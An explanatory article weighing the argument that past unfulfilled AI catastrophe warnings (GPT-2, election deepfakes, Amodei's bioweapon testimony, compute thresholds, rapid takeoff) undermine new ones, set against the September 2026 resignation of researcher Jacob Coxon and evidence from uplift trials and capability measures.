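# "Predicted AI catastrophes never arrived" as an argument against AI risk

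## What the argument says

People who build or study artificial intelligence have warned for years that it could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, lasting national damage or human extinction. Philip Ball, in Prospect, names some of the best-known sources of these warnings: Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* (the word means AI that outdoes people at nearly every kind of thinking), Stephen Hawking, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 partly to speak freely about the danger. No such catastrophe has happened. Sceptics often infer from this that new warnings of AI catastrophe deserve little belief, an inference known here as the argument from failed warnings.

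The argument came up often in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge amount of text. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe that "it could kill us all by the ...". The post had more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hinton told the BBC that this was "not unreasonable". Tim Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) quotes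 the rest of Hinton's answer, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Coxon and Hubinger both qualified their warnings, but the qualifications got much less attention. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Hubinger added that current models are not an extinction threat, and Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction". They fear a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

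Critics replied quickly. The Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) placed Coxon's sentence alongside one from Greta Thunberg about climate change and one from Paul Ehrlich, who said in 1970 that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death over the next ten years. "Never happened", the editors wrote of Ehrlich's famine. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) answered the 10% figure with a list of eminent people who had predicted ruinous wars. Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, reviewed the AI industry's earlier warnings about jobs, "unimaginable risks" and loss of control, and concluded that "none of that has come to pass".

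### Three versions

These replies reach similar conclusions from different records, and the differences matter for what could refute them.

The broadest version of the argument is that people have always feared new technology. At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in December 2024, Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, said that everything "from trains to electricity" was "considered the end of the world at some point". Her two examples are probably wrong. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds no apocalyptic fear of trains or electric light in the decades after 1860, when both entered ordinary city life. The closest thing it finds is a worry, mostly among intellectuals, that coal would run out. But it is sympathetic to the general idea, and its own long list of fears (nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and now AI) gives the broad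 version other examples to rest on.

A narrower version of the argument is only about AI. Kevin Roose, the *Times* columnist who moderated Guo's panel, said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Roose was describing how audiences react, without saying that they are right. Rohit Krishnan makes the argument himself in *The AI vibe shift*. Some governments had set limits based on the amount of computation used in training, and Krishnan takes 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) as the "supposed threshold of danger". He writes that developers have since passed it, even with models that anyone can download, and he sees no significant ill effects. This evidence is at least about AI itself, and Coxon and Hubinger accept it, since they too say that today's models will not kill everyone.

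The third version is about the people who give the warnings. Jones notes that Bill Gates promised in 2004 to end spam within two years, and that Elon Musk said fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars in ten years. These were promises rather than warnings, and they suggest that such men overrate technology in general. Krishnan gives a better example, John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the weapons of 1980 would make the globe "dangerously small", and who had been sure enough of a Soviet nuclear attack to favour bombing Moscow first.

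Anyone who uses the third version has to apply it to sceptics as well. Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, applies it to Pinker, a psychologist and one of the best-known critics of AI doom. Alexander says that Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that language models would get much more capable, and that each time the next generation was much more capable.

### The six steps

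Whichever record it draws on, the argument needs six steps.

1. Someone predicted a catastrophe. This fails if the person only called something possible, or only proposed a safeguard.
2. The time for it has passed. This fails if the warning had no date, if the date lies ahead, or if the warning depended on a condition that nobody has yet met.
3. Nothing like it happened. A real harm of the predicted kind, even a much smaller one, would put this in doubt.
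4. It did not happen because the warners overestimated the danger, and prevention or luck had little to do with it. Evidence that people acted on the warning and that their action made the difference would defeat this, and so would evidence of a narrow escape.
5. The new warnings are of the same kind as the old. This fails if they rest on different evidence, or concern systems that differ from the earlier ones in the respect that makes them dangerous.
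6. So the new warnings deserve less belief. Even with everything above granted, this fails if a reliable warner would have had just as many quiet years, as happens when a danger is real but unlikely in any one year.

Ehrlich's famine prediction meets the first three steps because he gave a number and a ten-year limit, and the limit ran out. That the famine "never happened" establishes step 3 but none of the later steps. One of Mueller's examples has a problem at an earlier step. Hans Morgenthau wrote in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear third world war, but he gave no year in that sentence. Strictly speaking, his prediction has not failed. Most people would rightly say that it looks weaker after 47 years than it did after five, so an undated warning can lose credibility without being refuted.

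Step 4 is harder to defend than it looks, but Krishnan offers a reason for it. He argues that engineers find and fix faults as they build, since nobody would use a product that kept blowing up, and that limited money and energy and slow-moving organisations hold back the remaining danger. On this account, prevention is part of the reason the predicted catastrophes didn't arrive. Krishnan can fairly say that the people who gave the warnings didn't account for ordinary repair. Whether ordinary repair would also catch the failure Coxon fears depends on whether the first bad failure leaves somebody able to fix things. Krishnan is more cautious about von Neumann, writing that "there isn't an easy answer" to why war has killed fewer people than the weapons would allow.

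### Kinds of warning

Steps 1 and 2 turn on what sort of statement the warner made. Four sorts regularly go by the name of "prediction".

A dated prediction gives a time by which an event will happen, so anyone can check it. As Prospect recalls, some scientists around the time of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, expected machines with human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades, but they were wrong. Clean examples that involve catastrophe are harder to find. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 with Alexander as a co-author, comes fairly close, because in one of its endings an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Steven Pinker (2026) remarks that 2027, the authors' modal (single most likely) year, was about six weeks away when he wrote. He also reports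 that their median estimates were "somewhat longer", which means that they thought a later date more likely than not. Since the median was later and the passage he quotes puts the killing in 2030, the end of 2027 will not settle much about the prediction.

A conditional warning is a claim that harm will or may follow if some condition is met. One example is the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means superintelligence. As long as nobody has built superintelligence, humanity's survival is not evidence against the warning.

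A probability estimate, such as Hubinger's "more than 10%", is a number for how likely an event is. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% thinks it probably won't happen, so a quiet decade is only weak evidence against their estimate. The usual way to check such estimates is to score many together and see whether events rated at 10% happen about one time in ten, but this can't be done for extinction. Harford describes two tests that Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, set for a checkable forecast. It must be tied to an objective measure, and it must have a deadline, so that people can wait and see whether it comes true. Waiting works poorly for a forecast of extinction because nobody would be left to check it if it came true. In a project that Tetlock has joined, AI forecasters therefore also estimate the chance of smaller disasters, starting at a billion pounds of damage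 or a thousand deaths, which people would be around to count. Those forecasters put the chance of AI killing around a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

A precautionary proposal is a call to act because harm is possible, without a prediction that it will happen. Coxon suggested temporarily banning improvements to models' capabilities. That may be a good idea or a terrible one, but it isn't a prediction, so it can't turn out true or false. The same goes for a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. If those models turn out to be harmless, the rule-makers may have set the threshold too low, but they didn't make a false prediction.

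Coxon's own sentence shows how much hangs on this. Suppose that the decade ends with 2030 and that nothing terrible happens in it.

| How someone reads "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Status in autumn 2026 | Status in January 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will kill everyone by then | Pending | Failed |
| AI will kill everyone by then if companies build a self-improving superintelligence they cannot control | Pending | Failed if they built one in time; otherwise untested |
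| There is about a 10% chance of it | Pending | Slightly less credible, not refuted |
| It is possible, with no number given | Untestable | Untestable |
| People who build AI believe it could happen | Checkable now | Checkable |

The last row is closest to what he wrote and probably the easiest to defend. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The median respondent gave extinction or a comparably bad outcome a 5–10% chance, depending on how the question was worded. The survey does not confirm the part about the end of the decade. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects extinction by 2030 outright, but still thinks Coxon is well placed to describe the thinking inside the two companies.

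Retelling a statement can change its meaning. The Irish Times combined two statements when it reported a "more than 10 per cent chance" that everyone would be dead by the next football World Cup, in 2030. The percentage was Hubinger's, but it covered a decade ending in 2036. The earlier date came from Coxon's post, which gave no percentage. If the catastrophe has not happened by 2031, someone may hold this forecast against both men, though neither made it. Issues & Insights similarly groups quotations of different kinds. Ehrlich's is a dated prediction. Thunberg's, as quoted there, says that climate change will wipe out humanity *unless* people stop using fossil fuels within five years. That is a deadline for giving up the fuels, and the sentence gives no date for the end of humanity. Only Ehrlich's had plainly failed by September 2026.

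### Other reasons for doubt

Many people think AI is unlikely to cause human extinction for reasons unrelated to anyone's record of predictions. A rough way to separate those reasons from the argument from failed warnings is to imagine that nobody had warned about AI before September 2026. That argument would then have no evidence, but the following objections would be as strong as they are now.

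Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most of the scenarios preposterous, including the machine that turns human bodies into paperclips. He also denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can be scaled up without limit, since a system can know only what it has learned from observation and experiment. Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford, calls AI catastrophe "a made-up risk" that people take seriously because of science fiction, and compares it to aliens landing tomorrow, in a conversation with Yascha Mounk titled *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objects to the numbers attached to the risk because nobody has a framework for producing them. Others, including Paris Marx in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, say the warnings are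 marketing.

The argument from failed warnings is hard to combine with the objection that forecasts of AI extinction can't be tested. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation makes that objection in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), calling such forecasts "prophecies" that each rest on "critical untestable assumptions". He may well be right, but a claim that nobody can test has not failed a test, so a sceptic can't make both complaints about the same warning.

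### Who uses it, and for what

Guo, an investor, offered the argument as a reason not to worry about extinction. Officials have used it too. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Krishnan concludes that developers should make AI safe by fixing problems as they arise and should not have to prove it safe in advance. Mueller, a scholar of war, treats the whole subject as alarmism.

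Jones, writing for Pull the Plug, a campaign against the AI industry, has a different aim. He complains that talk of extinction flatters the companies and may hide everyday harms such as copyright theft. So the same premises are used both by people who want governments to leave AI companies alone and by people who want those companies reined in. Neither conclusion follows from step 6, which is only about how far to believe the next warning of catastrophe. To reach a policy, Krishnan also needs his claim about how engineering works, and Jones needs his claim about what the companies are already doing.

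## What was predicted about AI, and what happened

Anyone can check the first three steps of the argument against the record: somebody predicted a catastrophe, the time for it ran out, and nothing like it happened. The warnings that sceptics cite most often range from OpenAI's refusal to release a text generator in 2019 to a forecast about office jobs whose deadline is more than three years away. Few of the original warnings included a date. The clearest public failure concerns elections, where people feared lies rather than mass death.

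### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers it learns in training), and declined to release it. The fears in the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), were fairly small, though people still bring up the decision as the time OpenAI thought a harmless text generator too dangerous for the public. The company listed misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords). It gave no date or probability for any of these. It also called its decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

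OpenAI then released the model in steps, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. MIT Technology Review reported that the plan to release progressively larger versions came only in May, so people who remember the February announcement as a refusal to release the full model are right.

In November OpenAI reported its findings from nine months of monitoring GPT-2. People in a Cornell survey gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but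 no code and no actual cases. In a longer report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company conceded that the threat from less skilled users was less immediate than it had first thought.

OpenAI worried about misuse, looked for it and found none, so it probably overrated the danger of that particular model, although it admitted that it couldn't know about every threat. This counts modestly against OpenAI's judgement, but it is very weak evidence about warnings of catastrophe, because nobody at OpenAI had given one.

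### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The laboratories went on to build much more powerful systems, and no catastrophe followed.

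The letter proposed a precaution. The signatories asked whether people should build minds that might eventually outnumber and replace them, but they didn't predict that this would happen or say when it might. Six months was the length of the proposed pause, though people retelling the story can easily mistake it for a deadline for the disaster.

A sceptic can fairly answer that people ask for an emergency stop only when they think the danger is close. Some signatories probably did think so, and any who signed because they expected the next generation of models to be catastrophic should count the years since then as evidence against that belief. But people signed for many reasons, and we can't tell from the text how many signed for this one.

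The May 2023 statement is even harder to treat as a forecast. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no date or probability and proposed no particular policy. Many people disagree with the ranking, but three years without an AI catastrophe don't settle the disagreement, just as three years without a nuclear war wouldn't show that nuclear war is a low priority.

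### Deepfakes and the elections of 2024

Warnings about the 2024 elections could be checked once the elections were over. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, named misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk, and wrote that AI was amplifying false information "that could destabilize societies". Headlines carried similar warnings about deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio made with AI.

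Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had predicted the opposite. They argued that AI makes lies easier to produce but not easier to distribute, and that distribution is the hard part of an influence campaign. They tested this in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, by reviewing every case in WIRED magazine's worldwide database of AI use in elections.

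In 39 of the 78 cases nobody was trying to deceive anyone. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that hiring a video editor or voice actor to make something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also found that fakes made by ordinary editing were far more common than AI fakes. In the US campaign the News Literacy Project found seven times as many, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one.

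Kapoor and Narayanan discuss the database's weaknesses. Seventy-eight cases is surprisingly few for a year of elections worldwide, so it may be missing many, although a similar list from the German Marshall Fund had only 133. A count of fakes also doesn't measure how many votes they changed.

Later evidence mostly points the same way. The most famous fake of the year was a robocall in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. It took 20 minutes and one dollar to make, according to PolitiFact, and it stood out partly because nobody did it again. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told PolitiFact that AI had driven neither of two major false stories in the campaign's last weeks, one about immigrants eating pets and the other about hurricane relief. Daniel Schiff, who studies political deepfakes, did think they had stirred up hostility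 between the parties "seemingly quite effectively". But *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025), which Schiff co-wrote, found that deceptive deepfakes are only a fraction of the political ones in circulation, even at election time.

The prediction that AI fakes would swamp the 2024 elections failed, and the sceptics who had said it would fail deserve credit. The World Economic Forum's warning is harder to call wrong because it said only that false information "could" destabilise societies. The crying-wolf comparison fits this part of the AI record best. Kapoor and Narayanan point to similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019, before the 2020 US election, and over Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. The same fear, based on the same idea of how the harm would come about, has had several chances to come true. That is a good reason to doubt the next warning of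 a flood of election fakes, but little reason to doubt warnings that rest on a different mechanism, such as the one Amodei gave the Senate.

### Amodei's testimony on biological weapons

The most specific of these warnings came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that AI systems could already fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, "but incompletely and unreliably" (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). He saw "a substantial risk" that, without suitable guardrails, the systems would be able to supply all the missing pieces within two to three years, which could greatly widen the range of people technically able to carry out a large-scale attack.

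The two to three years ended between July 2025 and July 2026. No large-scale biological attack has happened, but this does not show that Amodei's prediction failed, because he predicted a capability, with hedges, and did not predict that anyone would use it. An attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out, gets past the safeguards, obtains the materials and succeeds in the laboratory. Few people would try, so years without an attack are weak evidence about what AI makes possible. If AI had doubled the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 2%, a year with no attack would still be 98% likely, compared with 99% without the AI.

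If people remember a stronger prediction, Amodei is partly to blame. His spoken version, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, leaves out the condition about guardrails and goes straight from the missing pieces to "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks".

#### The laboratory trial

The best public test of the capability began just before Amodei's window opened. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a properly equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had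 the internet with AI tools blocked. The only instruction participants received was safety training and a short course on using AI.

Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus common in gene therapy standing in for a dangerous one. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2% of that group) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

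That is no sign of a benefit, but so few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a fairly large one. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Results on the individual tasks hinted that AI helped. People with AI did better in four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

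A group of forecasters also mispredicted the trial's results. Biologists, other specialists and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. Both forecasts were much too high, and the forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate when it made no visible difference. A sceptic can fairly count this as a failed prediction, and it is a clearer one than most because the forecasters gave numbers for something that other people then measured.

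What newer models might do depends partly on why the AI didn't help more. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, which suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Better chatbots might not help much with those skills. But the models also made errors that better models could avoid, particularly about the DNA sequences and chemicals that people needed for assembling DNA. A later analysis of the transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, which Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice.

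Results on computer-based tasks were very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, and those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. Experts using only the internet were also tested on four of the sets, and the novices with AI did better than them on three. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

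#### What Anthropic says about its own models

Anthropic sorts chemical and biological risk into two levels. A model at the lower level, CB-1, can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. A model at the higher level, CB-2, can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

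Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic states without qualification in the opening summary that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but writes in the detailed chapter that it is hard to be fully confident and that it classifies its models conservatively.

The results behind that judgement are mixed. The model scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology questions, where experts averaged 0.22. Biologists who tried to plan attacks with its help gave it a median mark of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model the top mark, which is for insight at the level of a world-leading specialist. Reviewers also caught it making errors of scale by factors of ten and giving doses that turned out to be guesses. Experts, who need the model's help least, are the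 most likely to notice such mistakes.

When Anthropic assessed whether the earlier Mythos 5 had reached the higher level, it found the question "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that the decision depends heavily on tests that people have to run by hand.

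Amodei's forecast of capability seems to have been partly fulfilled. By Anthropic's account, today's models supply many of the missing pieces to people who have some training, though not reliably all of them. The guardrail condition doesn't prevent this check, since Anthropic ran many of its tests on a version of the model without the usual safeguards. But Amodei runs the company that is assessing his forecast. Its tests also mostly measure plans and answers, where AI does best. The one large trial of hands-on laboratory work used models from the very start of Amodei's forecast window, and nobody has published a comparable trial with the models of 2026.

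Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Experts disagreed about how serious these cases were. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* quotes Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who was "very, very worried" about AI that speeds up advanced biology but also wrote that none of it was evidence of an imminent attack.

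### Entry-level office jobs

In May 2025, Amodei also told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Critics often count this forecast among the predicted catastrophes, though it isn't one in the sense used here. Jones, for example, includes warnings about jobs among the predictions and says that "none" has come to pass.

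It is too early to call Amodei's forecast wrong, because the five years end in May 2030. Someone who judges it in 2026 is holding him to the earliest date he gave and ignoring the latest. The forecast would have been better if he had said what would count as fulfilling it. Official statistics will show whether unemployment has reached 10%, but they have no category for entry-level white-collar jobs. If many of those jobs do disappear, people will argue about how many were lost because of AI.

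### Sacks and the rapid takeoff

In August 2025, David Sacks wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong", referring to predictions of a rapid takeoff. In that scenario, the leading AI model gets good enough to improve itself, leaves its rivals far behind and quickly becomes a superintelligence. Sacks saw the opposite happening: the leading models had similar scores, and the companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought shouldn't be possible if one of them had taken off. He added that the race could change.

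Sacks was right about the models he could see. If the lead keeps changing hands, no company has pulled far ahead yet, at least with a released model. Companies also have models that the public never sees. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic has withheld one before. The changing lead can't show that the prediction failed, because the prediction is conditional. A takeoff is meant to begin only once AI can do most of the work of AI research. *AI 2027*, the best-known version of the prediction, does give dates, but they hadn't arrived when Sacks wrote.

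Anthropic's reports from 2026 suggest that the condition is still unmet. Claude writes a large majority of the code that goes into the company's production systems, and according to The Next Web, the company says its research is significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also reports no sustained doubling of its pace of progress attributable to AI, and says the model is not close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, reached findings consistent with this. Models now do so well on Anthropic's clearest tests that the tests can no longer be used to measure improvement, so the company could find it hard to tell when the condition has been met.

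Sacks's point still has some merit. AI now does much of the coding at a leading laboratory, and so far this has usefully sped up the work without setting off runaway progress. People who expected this much automation to set it off should now be less confident, but the result is much weaker evidence against the view that runaway progress would start only after AI could replace the researchers.

### The cases together

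| Warning | What people said would or might happen | Deadline or condition | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 withheld, February 2019 | People could use it for fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing | None | Never a prediction of catastrophe; no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Laboratories should stop training models beyond GPT-4 for six months | None for any harm | Never a prediction |
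| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | None | Never a prediction |
| Election deepfakes, 2024 | AI fakes would swamp the elections | End of 2024 | Failed |
| Senate testimony, July 2023: capability | A substantial risk that AI could supply every missing step towards a biological weapon | July 2025 to July 2026, if guardrails were missing | Partly fulfilled |
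| Senate testimony, July 2023: harm | More people could become able to attack | None for an attack | Never a prediction of an attack |
| Forecasts for the laboratory trial | 27% of novices would finish with AI and 12% without | August 2025 | Failed |
| Entry-level jobs, May 2025 | Half could go, with unemployment at 10–20% | May 2030 at the latest | Pending |
| Rapid takeoff, as Sacks described it | One self-improving model would leave the rest behind | Once AI can do most AI research | Pending |

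Neither of the two failed predictions was a forecast of mass death, which counts against the claim that predicted AI catastrophes have repeatedly failed to arrive. But the list covers only well-known cases, and a broader search might find failed predictions of worse outcomes.

In December 2024 a writer who takes the risk of extinction seriously asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false. The writer had seen many people accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf without citing a single failed prediction. None of the replies met the standard, in the writer's view. Some people offered GPT-2. Others offered Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has said that AI could run out of control at any point but has repeatedly declined to say when. One reply pointed to a 2023 report by The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. The report put models trained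 with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations into a class that could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned (that is, if they pursued aims their makers didn't intend). The closest match was a claim, which the writer couldn't confirm, that a protest group called StopAI had warned on its website that any model above 10^23 operations might rapidly run out of control and cause extinction, and had later removed the warning.

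This is weak evidence that such predictions are rare. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of the writer's followers were on the same side of the debate and had less reason to search. The writer also decided what counted, and admitted to setting a high bar. Deleted predictions are hard to find this way, as the StopAI case shows. It would be much better to pick a list of prominent warners in advance, collect every dated claim they made over some period, and have people from both sides score the claims without knowing who made them. Still, the writer openly invited sceptics to produce their best example, and they didn't produce a good one. The writer also said that the accusation of crying wolf will be fair if AI capable of disempowering humanity hasn't appeared within ten years.

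### Thresholds that nothing happened at

Two of the replies to that request concerned amounts of computation, as does Krishnan's argument about 10^26 operations. Rules of this kind have used several thresholds. The pause letter set one at the level of GPT-4. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models above 10^26. Developers have passed all of these thresholds without a catastrophe.

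People understandably count this as a run of failed predictions. A number in a law looks like a measurement of where the danger starts, even when the law only requires a company to run tests or file a report. The people who argue for a threshold also tend to justify it by describing the worst thing a model above it might do. When a company then crosses the threshold on a particular day, that feels like the moment when the prediction should come true.

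People can want a safeguard without thinking that harm is likely. A 1% chance of killing a million people amounts to 10,000 deaths on average, which is reason enough to ask for tests. If a government sets its threshold at the point where each new model has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, it should expect 99 of every 100 models that cross the threshold to cause no serious harm.

Each harmless crossing is still some evidence against the government's 1% estimate, and the evidence adds up. Someone evenly split between believing that estimate and believing that these models are completely safe should lower their credence in the 1% from 50% to 49.7% after one harmless crossing. After 50 it should fall to about 38%, and after 100 to about 27%, provided that each model is a separate test. Real models are built in similar ways and often have safeguards, so 50 of them probably provide much less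 evidence than 50 separate tests. A harmless crossing would be much stronger evidence against a bolder claim. If the government had said that the first model across the line had a 90% chance of causing serious harm, the same person's credence in that claim should fall from 50% to 9% after a single harmless crossing.

There are better ways to find out that a threshold is in the wrong place than waiting several years to see whether a catastrophe happens. The most direct is to take models above the threshold, remove their safeguards and test whether they can do what the rule is meant to prevent. If they can't come close, the threshold is too low. The Future Society's lower limit of 10^23 was too low from the start. Before the report came out, Meta had already trained Llama 2 with more computation than that and let people download it, and it was clearly nowhere near able to threaten humanity.

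Tests can also show that a computation threshold is too high. In his testimony, Amodei estimated that the efficiency of training methods doubles roughly every year. If that rate had held, an ability that took 10^26 operations to produce in mid-2023 would have taken about 1.25 × 10^25 by mid-2026, one-eighth as much. A fixed threshold would then miss models it was meant to catch. Even if models above 10^26 operations have been harmless, a dangerous model might be below the threshold.

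A limit on capability avoids that problem, but the company applying it can usually rewrite it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The company says that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the new wording. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects laboratories to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it and seems harmless. If he is right, those crossings will never be recorded as crossings, even though they could have shown whether the old threshold was misplaced.

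## The reply that the dangerous systems had not yet been built

People who warn about AI usually dispute step 2 of the argument from failed warnings, the claim that the time for the predicted catastrophe has passed. They reply that most of the warnings were about systems above some level of capability, so the harmlessness of less capable systems doesn't test those warnings. Coxon and Hubinger, for example, say that today's models won't kill everyone but that a later one might.

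The reply works for warnings about systems that nobody has built yet, such as superintelligence or AI that can replace AI researchers. It doesn't work for OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 or the prediction that deepfakes would swamp the 2024 elections, because those warnings were about tools that already existed and events tested them.

### The moving frontier

The most capable AI systems improve quickly enough that each generation is partly a new case. A model's safe release is good evidence about that model, weaker evidence about its successor, and very weak evidence about a model several generations later. Similarly, if a drug harms nobody at 10 milligrams, a doctor can be fairly confident that 12 is safe but still knows almost nothing about 500.

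METR publishes the best-known measure of how far frontier AI has advanced. It gives models a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks while being timed. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR stresses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this is a measure of difficulty. It doesn't measure how long an AI can work alone, and an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do anybody's job for a day.

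When Roose described the crying-wolf problem in December 2024, OpenAI had just released o1. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), o1 could do tasks that took a person about 40 minutes. In its January tables, METR (2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, at 60 minutes. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. On this measure, the safe record Roose had in mind came from systems that could handle tasks less than a twentieth as long as those Claude Mythos Preview could do.

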